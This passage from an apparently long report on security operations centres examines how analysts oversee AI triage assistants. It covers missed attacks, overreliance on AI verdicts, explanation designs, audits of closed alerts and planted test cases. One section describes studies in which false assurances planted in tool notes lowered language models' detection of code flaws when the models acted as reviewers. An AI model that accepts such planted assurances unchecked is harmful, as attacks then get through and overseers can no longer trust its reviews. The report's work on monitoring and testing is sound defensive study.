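Some SOCs instead limit the share of analysts' time that goes to harmless alerts. Ghifiardi and Rachman evaluate three models with at most 10% of the selected alerts allowed to be harmless. They report that their best model selected about 11,000 alerts, none of them harmless. But the data contained 37,205 threats, so a SOC that stopped there would leave at least 70% of them unselected. The paper also reports that half of this model's top 10,487 alerts were harmless when it ranked them individually, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. In the worked example, 99.9% of reviewed closures are harmless, which would break any such limit, yet the reviews prevent losses of more than four times their cost. Ghifiardi and Rachman do say that a SOC should escalate more alerts when misses are expensive, and that its leaders should set the costs explicitly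 and update them every quarter.

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated analysts who have limited capacity to review alerts that software has flagged as malicious. The analysts confirm 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms, and the system acts automatically on any flagged alert that nobody reviews. When analysts can review 12% of the flagged alerts, the system stops 97.1% of attacks and acts on 12.6% of harmless events. When they review all of them, it stops 88.5% of attacks and acts on 0.7% of harmless events.

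In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, both kinds of error change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so the total cost does too, and it is always lowest when analysts review everything or nothing. The equations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that an intermediate amount of review is best. If analysts' pay is ignored, reviewing everything costs least unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as acting on a false alarm. Reviewing only some alerts could be best if analysts started with the most doubtful ones, but in the simulation they review a random selection.

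The direction of their result also doesn't apply to closures. A reviewer can only lower detection on flagged alerts, because the automatic action may stop the attack without review. But nothing happens after a closure unless someone reviews it, so reviewing closed alerts can only raise detection.

### An alert that nobody reads is also a miss

A SOC should compare the attacks an assistant would miss with those the SOC would otherwise miss by leaving alerts unread. Suppose a team has 500 hours for the 10,000 alerts, enough to read 2,000 of them.

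Without an assistant, and reading at random, the team would find about 3 of the 20 attacks. With the assistant that misses 40.4%, it could read the 200 flagged alerts in 50 hours and find about 10 attacks, assuming analysts confirm 88% of the real ones, as in the phishing trial. In the remaining 450 hours, it could read 1,800 of the alerts the assistant closed and find one more. At $100,000 per missed attack, the expected loss falls from about $1.7 million to $0.8 million, even with an assistant this poor. Most of the gain comes from the first 50 hours, so the team would keep most of it if managers cut the other 450. A team that already reads the most alarming alerts first would gain less.

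## Deciding what analysts review and what their screen shows

The cost rule identifies the closures that are worth an analyst's time, but the value of a review also depends on what the analyst sees. In the phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of the planted attacks when they judged alone and 54% when the agent's benign verdict was on the screen. A SOC can choose between five arrangements, or use different ones for different alerts:

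1. The assistant closes every alert it judges benign.
2. An analyst reviews every alert and sees the assistant's verdict from the start.
3. An analyst records a verdict, then sees the assistant's and may change the answer.
4. The assistant gathers the evidence, and the analyst decides without seeing a verdict.
5. The assistant closes only the types of alert on which it has a good record, and analysts decide the rest.

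### Closing every benign verdict

Bono argues for this arrangement because it frees most of the hours that analysts spend on harmless alerts, and that may be reason enough for a SOC that can't read its whole queue. But the SOC misses every attack the assistant misjudges, and these misses don't show up in its own figures, since the queue gets shorter and response times improve. The SOC finds out from a later alert or, as at Target, from an outsider.

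A SOC can detect one kind of failure from its own records. An agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed nearly every attack alert when its searches returned nothing. If a log source stops working, every search of it comes back empty, so the assistant will probably close more alerts and close them faster. The SOC can record whether the assistant retrieved anything before each closure and investigate a sudden rise in closures where it didn't. It can also adopt AIDA's rule that closing an alert requires a positive explanation or a complete search.

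### Showing the verdict with an explanation

Reviewing every alert with the verdict on screen keeps a person involved in each decision. In the phishing trial, this approach cut false alarms from 35% to 14% on emails the agent had cleared. It fails when the analyst accepts a wrong verdict, and the log then records an ordinary review. Managers may notice analysts taking only seconds to close alerts marked benign, or never opening the linked records. Neither proves a mistake, since most of those alerts are harmless.

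Vendors usually offer explanations as the remedy for overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested when this works in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

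The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but in small and medium-sized mazes people accepted wrong suggestions as often with it as without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort, since checking a route through a small maze takes about as long as solving the maze, while in a large maze checking is much easier than solving. In later studies, explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more.

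For a security alert, the closest equivalent to a highlighted maze route is a link that opens the exact login record behind the verdict. A paragraph of reasons is more like written directions ("left, up, right"), because the analyst has to turn it back into searches. But a wrong benign verdict often comes from a search that the assistant never made, and then the screen shows no evidence against the verdict, as a wall would against a wrong route. Errors were also more common in the mazes, where the AI was wrong one time in five. In the worked example with the poorer assistant, about one benign verdict in 1,200 is wrong, so an analyst who spent a minute checking each would work for about 20 hours per error.

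*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) also compared styles of explanation on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Rajhans manages software engineers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

| What the participant saw | Correct answers | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
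|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The best and worst styles differ by about 16 correct answers out of 96. Every participant got an explanation, so the study ranks the four styles but doesn't show whether any is better than no explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the assistant's recommendations were wrong. If they were mostly right, participants who simply agreed more often would have scored better. Trust rose in step with accuracy, which fits that reading. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire on which a higher number means more trust, whether or not the assistant deserves it. Rajhans reports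 that novices tended to accept the sentences of reasons uncritically, but gives no separate figures for students and analysts.

Working analysts describe a similar weakness. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts over three months. Participants said they were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. These are self-reports, but Bono's planted misses worked in the same way, since each carried a plausible explanation from a genuinely harmless email.

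Rastogi and colleagues recommend matching the detail to the analyst's role, with a short summary for Tier 1 and the underlying data for specialists. This would save time in triage, but it would give the least evidence to the people who close most of the alerts. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that Tier 1 analysts could put "blind faith" in an authoritative-looking explanation. A short summary is safer if each claim links to the record that supports it.

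Explanations may also make people worse at deciding. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They altered the AI's input data so that the AI was wrong half the time. They also showed 102 of the participants, chosen at random, which features had driven the AI's estimate. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

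Matschak and colleagues then modelled why people gave up right answers. Participants who found the AI more transparent trusted it more and held it more responsible for the result, and both of these were associated with giving up more right answers. Among participants who trusted the AI and held it responsible to the same degree, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer. The harmful effect through trust and responsibility was larger than this protective effect (0.43 against 0.26 on the model's scale).

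The evidence against explanations is weaker. The correlation between seeing them and giving up right answers was only 0.105, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in seven. Matschak and colleagues also measured trust after the tasks, so people who had followed the AI may have reported more trust to match what they had done. The results give reason to doubt that explanations protect analysts, but they don't establish that explanations harm them.

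Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a corrected probability of attack with a label for high, medium or low uncertainty. The label is high for probabilities between 45% and 55%. But at their ten-to-one cost ratio, the cut-off for escalating is 9.1%, so an alert at 10% would be labelled low uncertainty even though it barely qualifies for escalation. They also want analysts to escalate highly uncertain alerts that fall below the cut-off, but there can be none, because high uncertainty starts at 45%. The label would be more useful if it marked alerts close to the SOC's cut-off. Chowdhury and Tanvir have written a protocol for testing the display on people but have not yet run the test.

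### Having the analyst decide first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 crowd workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the first, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

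| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the 48% is not a figure for deciding first alone. Adding the AI's confidence to the plain explanation made no significant difference. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must also have made people reject some good advice. Judging from the table, when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. That would usually be worthwhile in triage, because wrongly rejecting a benign verdict leads to an unnecessary investigation, while wrongly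 accepting one can lead to a breach.

The benefit may not appear in expert work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Participants in the car experiment had also recorded their own answers first, but they still gave up one right answer on average. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve cars, so each participant had at most six right answers to give up, and they gave up at least one in six on average.

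Analysts may also resent the effort of deciding before they see the assistant's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A busy analyst can type "benign" on every alert to reveal the assistant's verdict. The signs of this are first answers that take a second or two and revisions that always move towards the assistant's verdict.

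A SOC therefore needs a rule for disagreements. If the analyst first answered "malicious" and the assistant's verdict is "benign", the alert could go to a colleague who has seen neither answer. Otherwise analysts can quietly change the first judgement that the arrangement was meant to protect. The rule takes a lot of staff time. If analysts raised false alarms at the same rate as unaided analysts in the phishing trial, about a third of the closures would need a second person.

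Making the first judgement added only about seven minutes over the whole queue in that trial. But if an alert takes 20 minutes of searching, making that judgement without help would lose most of the time that the assistant saves.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

For longer investigations, the assistant can do the searching and leave the judgement to the analyst. The Companion at the South Florida university came fairly close. Banstola and colleagues told analysts to treat its output as decision support, and its screenshots made the evidence easy to check, but its drafts still contained a verdict.

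In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller argues for leaving out the verdict because, even with cognitive forcing, the system explains only its own recommendation. Miller proposes that it instead present evidence for and against each possibility. For a login from a new country, the screen would list evidence of travel (a hotel booking, the employee's usual laptop) next to evidence of a stolen password (a new device, a changed mail-forwarding rule).

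Showing people evidence for each possibility, instead of a recommendation, has had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people who saw this evidence decided more accurately and overrelied less than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, though they rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the same approach brought no significant improvement and participants engaged little with the evidence. Neither paper studied security analysts. A SOC that tries this approach should check how often analysts open the records, because the evidence can't protect against overreliance if they don't read it.

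The assistant still chooses what to show. If it searched the wrong hour of logs, the page can look complete while the important record is missing. The page should list every search with its time window, including searches that returned nothing. Listing sources may not be enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people in one question-answering study overrelied less when a language model listed its sources, but the model did not explain how each source supported the answer. A line next to each record could explain this, for example "same laptop as the last 40 logins".

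Analysts who get no verdict may escalate more harmless alerts. This is easy to notice because the escalation queue grows, but missed attacks remain as hard to notice as before.

### Closing only alert types with a record

Many SOCs may prefer a compromise in which the assistant must prove accurate on each type of alert before it can close that type on its own. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a Help Net Security column, supports this approach, but its writer works at Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. According to the column, teams start with recommendations that an analyst approves and allow automatic action once the system has a record of accurate conclusions. Its example is Invisible Technologies, a customer that cut its average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. The column doesn't report how many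 attacks were missed, so these figures don't show that the system's conclusions were accurate.

The arrangement also fits Tilbury and Flowerday's finding that analysts prefer fully human or fully automated handling, since each alert gets one or the other.

Only attacks that the assistant caught should count toward a good record. If one alert in 500 is an attack, a run of 1,000 correct verdicts probably contains about two attacks, and an assistant that misses 30% of attacks would catch both about half the time. To be reasonably sure that the miss rate for one type of attack is below 5%, the SOC needs about 59 attacks of that type with none missed. Few SOCs will see 59 real attacks of one type in a year.

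An ordinary program should decide which alerts belong to the harmless type, using facts such as which rule fired, which machine was involved and whether the server rejected the request. If the assistant decides, an attack that it misreads as harmless will be closed automatically. Attackers can also imitate a type that closes automatically, and an assistant's accuracy can fall as the alerts change, as recall did on one alert type at Baidu. A jump in closures, or closures involving new accounts or machines, is a reason to return the type to analysts until someone finds the cause.

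### Using a second model as the reviewer

A second model can recheck thousands of closed alerts for cents each. With GPT-4.1, AIDA's two reviewing roles caught none of the wrongly dismissed attacks, but they used the same model as the investigator. Research on code review suggests that a different model might not be much more likely to reject a verdict.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, examined how language models treat another tool's claims. They used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each with a version containing a security flaw and the repaired version. They ran 16,572 audits on eleven model configurations from four vendors. In each audit, the model judged whether a function was vulnerable. In most conditions, it also received notes from an analysis program about which checks protected each risky operation.

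Some of the notes were false. False assurances stated that a missing check was present and cited a line of code that did something else. False alarms stated that a check was missing from the repaired version, which contained it. The models could disprove either kind by reading the function.

The two kinds of false note had different effects. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. Liu and Gao then registered their prediction internally and tested seven new models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

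The models seem to have failed mostly because they didn't check the claims against the code. Deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. One model, qwen-plus, disputed assurances more often than alarms. False assurances did not mislead it in the first test, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on a later set of functions.

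Liu and Gao tried several remedies for deepseek-chat:

| Remedy | Accuracy with false assurances |
|---|---|
| Presenting assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% on the first functions, but only 38% to 45% on new ones |
| Judging the code before seeing the notes | About 5 points higher |
| Checking each claim in a separate request and listing the refuted ones | 54% to 66% on 300 unseen pairs |

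The gain from 38% to 45% could easily be due to chance, so a SOC that tunes its prompt on a small set of alerts could be misled by a similar gain. The separate check did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, accuracy rose by 6 points, which could also be due to chance.

A model that reviews an assistant's closures reads benign verdicts with reasons, and such assurances are the kind of claim these models were least likely to check. Reviewing closures is probably harder than reviewing code, because a model can find a missing check by reading one function but may need to search the logs again to catch a misjudged login. The second model should therefore receive the alert and access to the logs, without the assistant's verdict or summary. If the SOC also wants it to check the assistant's reasoning, a separate request should ask it to test each factual claim, such as whether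 an address belongs to the company's VPN.

Even a weak second model may be worth its price. In the worked example, the assistant that misses 3.1% of attacks leaves an expected loss of about $62,000. Having a second model investigate its 9,800 closures would cost about $1,100 at AIDA's price per alert. If the second model wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, as AIDA did, having analysts review those would cost about $1,800 more. The SOC would break even if the second model caught about 6% of the missed attacks. Having analysts review all the closures would cost $147,000. But a second model that caught only 6% would still miss the other 94%, so a SOC shouldn't treat its approval as a substitute for a person's review where a miss is very expensive.

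### Five alert types

The assignment below is for a SOC with the costs in the worked example.

| Alert | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Someone scans a public web server | Automatic closing by type |
| An employee reports a suspicious email | Analyst decides first |
| An employee copies a confidential file to a USB stick | Review with the verdict shown |
| An ordinary account logs in from a new country | Automatic closing by type once the miss rate is low, with a second model checking |
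| An administrator's account logs in from a new country | Evidence without a verdict |

Web server scans are the easiest alerts to hand over to the model, because an analyst's review of one prevents only about $0.28 in losses. An ordinary program should confirm that the server rejected every request and that the same address didn't log in afterwards. Any alert that fails either check goes to an analyst, since a scan followed by a login may be a break-in.

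Reported emails are worth an analyst's time if the SOC has the staff. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, and the phishing rate in Bono's sample, about one cleared email in 37 is phishing. Reviewing one takes an analyst two minutes and costs $2. Unaided analysts catch 83% of the attacks but wrongly flag about 35% of the harmless emails. Even if a colleague spends 15 minutes on each false alarm, review saves money when a missed phishing email costs more than about $320 on average. A SOC that can't review every report should start with the emails the agent flags and accept automatic closing for the rest.

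For alerts about files copied to a USB stick, the screen can show the analyst the verdict from the start. The evidence is one file, its confidentiality label and the rule about it, so checking the explanation takes seconds. Similar harmless alerts also tend to come in batches, which the assistant can group. If the employee has just resigned, the SOC should have the analyst decide before seeing the verdict, because copying a customer list may be the whole attack.

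Whether analysts should review logins by ordinary accounts depends on how often the assistant misses attacks. At a miss rate of 40.4%, reviewing a login alert the assistant closed costs $15 and prevents about $48 in losses. At 3.1%, the same review prevents about $4. Review is worth its cost only when the miss rate is above about 13%, so analysts should keep deciding these alerts until the SOC has evidence that its assistant's miss rate on them is lower. After that, the assistant can close an alert if it finds a positive explanation, such as a travel booking and the employee's usual laptop, and a second model that has not seen the verdict reaches the same conclusion.

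Reviewing closed alerts on administrators' accounts and critical servers prevents far more loss than it costs with either assistant. But an intruder with an administrator's password looks like an administrator, so an experienced analyst is likely to believe a benign explanation. The assistant should show the evidence for both benign and malicious activity and list the searches that found nothing. It can still record a verdict that the analyst doesn't see. If the analyst closes an alert that the assistant judged malicious, a colleague should review it before the closure takes effect.

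## Auditing closed alerts and testing analysts with known cases

To choose between these arrangements, a SOC needs to know how many attacks the assistant misses and how often analysts accept its errors for each alert type. Ordinary records don't show either, because an attack closed as harmless looks like any other closed alert. The SOC has to search its closed alerts for errors or create test cases with known answers.

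### Why random checks find so little

The obvious way to audit closed alerts is to reread a random sample of them. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, describes how analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs, recheck a random 5% of the alerts the system processes. PwC, which sells an agent that reviews tickets, puts the usual sample at about 10%. The table applies both rates to the worked example with the poorer assistant, where 8 of the 9,800 closed alerts are attacks. It assumes 15 minutes per check and a reviewer who recognises every attack.

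| Share of closures reread | Closures | Hours | Missed attacks found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 490 | 123 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 10% | 980 | 245 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 37.5% | 3,675 | 919 | 3 | 2% |

Even the 919 hours of review in the last row would give only a rough estimate of how many attacks the closed alerts contain. If the reviewers found exactly three attacks, the full set of closed alerts could plausibly contain from 3 to about 20. Reviewers who recognise 83% of attacks, like the unaided analysts in the phishing trial, would have to reread about 4,400 closed alerts to expect to find three.

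A sample with no errors is also easy to misread. If a share *x* of closures are attacks, the chance that *n* random checks find none is $(1-x)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$x \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 500 checks without an error, the SOC can conclude only that fewer than about 0.6% of its closures are attacks. That limit equals about 59 missed attacks among the 9,800 closures, almost three times the 20 attacks in the entire queue.

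*How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) explains how the security provider Expel chooses how many alerts to audit using ISO 2859-1, a manufacturing standard for inspecting batches of goods. In its example, which uses made-up numbers, an inspector checks 20 of a day's 500 alerts, and the day fails if there are more than four defects. Under that rule, a SOC that mishandled 10% of its alerts would pass on about 96% of days. This kind of inspection suits frequent faults, such as missing notes or skipped steps, but is not sensitive enough to detect missed attacks. Expel used the results to find reports worth automating.

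Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, applies the same standard to AI-written analyses at the security provider InfoGuard. Missing a serious attack falls into the strictest of three error classes, and reviewers check critical cases more often than minor ones. Software picks the cases at random each week, so nobody can influence the selection. Checks become stricter when quality falls and lighter when it stays high.

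The last rule is risky when errors are rare. If the SOC split the 9,800 closures into 20 equal batches, each would contain 0.4 missed attacks on average, and a 5% sample of each batch would include none of them 98% of the time. The SOC would then reduce its checks because the samples were too small to catch the missed attacks. Bortoluzzi doesn't report how many missed attacks the checks at InfoGuard have found.

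PwC's agent reviews every ticket instead of a sample, but it assesses the work against the SOC's own procedures. An analyst can follow the procedure correctly and still close an alert about a real attack, for example if the procedure doesn't require checking what the account did next.

### Sampling more where a miss costs more

The SOC can find more errors in the same number of hours by rereading a larger share of the closures where a miss would be expensive. The table uses the three groups of closures from the cost example.

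| Closures | Missed attacks | Share reread | Hours | Finds, on average | Missed attacks each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on administrator accounts and critical servers | 1.5 | 100% | 100 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3,400 on ordinary accounts and laptops | 4.5 | 10% | 85 | 0.45 | 10 |
| 6,000 on scans of public web servers | 2 | 1% | 15 | 0.02 | 100 |

These 200 hours would uncover about two missed attacks on average, compared with 0.65 for a purely random sample of the same size. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, the SOC has to weight each one it finds by the last column, since one missed attack in a 10% sample suggests about ten in the group. The 1% sample of web server scans will almost never find anything, but without it the SOC could not discover that it had wrongly put a dangerous kind of alert in that group.

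The sample should include alerts closed by analysts as well as those closed by the assistant. Bugal, the Sophos executive, told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions. It makes sense to check most heavily then, but the checks have to continue afterwards because the alerts can change.

### Working back from confirmed incidents

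Every confirmed incident gives the SOC a set of alerts whose true answer it now knows. An investigator lists the accounts, machines and addresses the intruder used, then searches the closed alerts for all of them, starting from the estimated date of entry. The search should include alerts that a suppression rule silenced. For each wrong closure, the investigator records who or what closed it and which of three things went wrong:

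1. The evidence was in the logs and nobody looked at it.
2. Someone looked at the evidence and explained it away.
3. The logs contained nothing that distinguished the attack from ordinary work.

The first two are overreliance if the analyst was following the assistant's verdict, and the third calls for better logging.

This takes little extra work because the team is already investigating the incident, and the errors it finds are real. But it can't give a miss rate. If ten incidents produced 40 alerts and the assistant had closed 12 of them, the true miss rate is probably higher than 30%, because an attack whose alerts were all closed may never become a confirmed incident.

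### Replaying known attacks

To measure the miss rate directly, the SOC can send attacks through its own queue.

1. Choose attacks from past incidents and from red-team exercises, covering each alert type the assistant is allowed to close.
2. Act them out on real systems under controlled conditions, or copy the old records with new dates and names. The supporting records must be in the SIEM as well as the alert, or the assistant's searches will come back empty and the test will measure the wrong thing.
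3. Let the detectors, the assistant and the analysts handle the attack as usual.
4. Record where the attack was lost. The detectors may have raised no alert, the assistant may have closed it, or an analyst may have rejected a correct warning.
5. Label the test records afterwards so that neither an analyst nor the assistant later uses them as a precedent.

If the assistant misses 5 of 50 replayed attacks, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably between 3% and 22%. In the worked example, 25,000 alerts would contain about 50 real attacks, and the SOC would not know about the ones it had missed. The 50 replays have to be different attacks, or they will mostly measure how consistently the assistant judges the same attack.

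Replays test only for attacks someone thought to include. Past incidents are attacks the SOC eventually noticed, so they may be easier to recognise than the ones it never found.

### Planting wrong verdicts

A replay measures the whole process, but if the assistant makes few errors, the SOC learns little about how analysts respond to them. To measure that, the SOC has to introduce errors itself, as Bono did in Microsoft's experiment.

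1. Take an attack that the SOC has already dealt with and turn it into a new alert. Check that the evidence against a benign verdict is within the analyst's reach.
2. Attach a benign verdict, with an explanation from a harmless alert of the same type.
3. Give the same alert to other analysts without a verdict, to learn how many would miss the attack anyway.
4. Plant some harmless alerts with malicious verdicts too. Otherwise an analyst who rejects everything the assistant proposes gets a perfect score.
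5. Reveal the test as soon as the analyst has recorded a decision.

Suppose that analysts accept 23 of 50 planted benign verdicts, or 46%. The usual approximation for the 95% range is

$$0.46 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{50}} = 0.46 \pm 0.14$$

so the true rate lies roughly between 32% and 60%. This is precise enough to show that the team has a problem, but not to compare two screen designs. To detect a fall from 46% to 30% with reasonable reliability (an 80% chance), the SOC would need about 140 planted errors under each design.

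Testing an analyst with only five known cases is far too imprecise to judge that individual. If an analyst accepts three wrong verdicts out of five, the 95% confidence interval for their true acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

### What the routine measures leave out

Most SOCs already have figures that seem to measure how carefully analysts review the assistant's work, but each of them can look good while attacks get through.

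| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Whether the verdict was right. |
| Override rate | The direction of the changes. At the university SOC, none of them affected a benign verdict. |
| Time per review | What the analyst did with the time. A long review may mean a ticket left open over lunch. |
| Reopened incidents | Wrong closures that nobody discovered. |
| Score on a checklist | Wrong verdicts that the analyst reached by following every step. |
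| Acceptance of planted errors | Kinds of error that nobody planted. |

These figures are still useful for deciding where to look. If review times for one alert type fall by half in a month while its acceptance rate reaches 100%, the SOC should plant its next test errors in alerts of that type.

### Why rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

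*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average is probably too high.

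The effect also appears in experiments on email security. In a simulated office job with 300 emails, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that a low share of phishing could also make people worse at telling phishing from legitimate email. Caruso and colleagues found a different pattern, but Sarno and Neider's participants performed close to chance throughout, so their results may not apply to trained analysts.

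An assistant that does its job well can make the problem worse. In the worked example, one alert in 500 is an attack, but among the alerts the poorer assistant closes, only one in 1,200 is.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right about a case, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong.

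### Whether planted cases make analysts more alert

Adding known attacks to the queue raises the proportion of alerts that are attacks, which might counteract the prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In the first experiment, 10% of the 250 ordinary searches contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. With these extra searches, the students found more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

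The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students found more real targets of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because students looked first at items that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often. On this evidence, a SOC that plants only phishing emails shouldn't expect its analysts to get better at spotting stolen passwords.

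Other experiments found an increase in false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, a data-labelling company. In every condition, a fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When the proportion of cancerous images among the known images with feedback was half instead of a fifth, participants missed fewer cancerous images among the unlabelled ones but raised more false alarms.

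Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted targets with having two people search every image, at the same workload. In their second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms but did not convincingly improve participants' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. Participants had been told about the planted targets, as analysts in a SOC would probably have to be. Becker's letters were much easier to tell apart than a harmless login and one made with a stolen password, so the trade-off that Chen and Howe found seems more likely in a SOC. Planted targets may still be worth using for administrator accounts, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

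Planting enough cases to have this effect would take a lot of time. Chen and Howe's planted targets raised the share of searches containing one from 4% to 44%. For attacks to make up 10% of the reviews in the administrator group, a SOC would have to add about 44 planted cases to the 400 real closures, which would take analysts 11 hours. Reaching 10% across all 9,800 closures would take about 1,100 cases and 270 hours. A SOC can measure its analysts with 50 cases, so it makes sense to plant cases mainly for that purpose.

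Telling analysts after each alert that "benign" was correct could make them more likely to miss the next attack. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every search, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted cases, and recommend it especially for those that people miss.

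Known cases can also correct reviewers' judgements after the fact. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, then used the known images to adjust the answers:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, *f(p)* is the corrected probability, and the known cases determine α and β. In one set of results, about 75% of the images with an average rating between 29% and 43% were cancerous, so the formula raised those ratings. When a fifth of the known images were positive, averaging nine people's answers and then correcting the average resulted in about 9% misses, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no answers. But correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses from 35–40% to about 60%. A SOC can't usually spare nine analysts per alert, so it has little reason to use this method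 for routine reviews.

### What the tests cost

Reviewing 50 planted errors at 15 minutes each takes analysts about 12 hours, and preparing the errors could take longer. The tests also take attention away from real alerts, so an overloaded SOC should plant errors where the miss rate matters most.

Testing analysts with known cases can also damage trust. Analysts who discover that colleagues have been feeding them false verdicts may start to doubt every alert or resent the people responsible. Airports have long dealt with this problem, and many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using the system detected more threats than those without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. US screeners whose monthly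 results fall below a standard must take extra training. A SOC should announce that it runs tests without saying when. With only five cases per analyst, it should use the results to improve the process.

The airport programme also shows how easily test results can go unused. In 2016, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that some airports had not sent their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited the Transportation Security Administration's ability to use the results for training.

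The most serious risk of these tests is confusion during a real attack. An analyst who suspects a test may respond slowly to a genuine alert, and a team that mistakes a test for an attack may lock out an employee or shut down a server. Analysts should treat every alert as real until someone tells them it is a test, which should happen before anyone isolates a machine. A duty manager should hold the list of current tests, be able to confirm within a minute whether an alert is one of them, and suspend all testing once an incident begins.

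### Keeping up unaided skill

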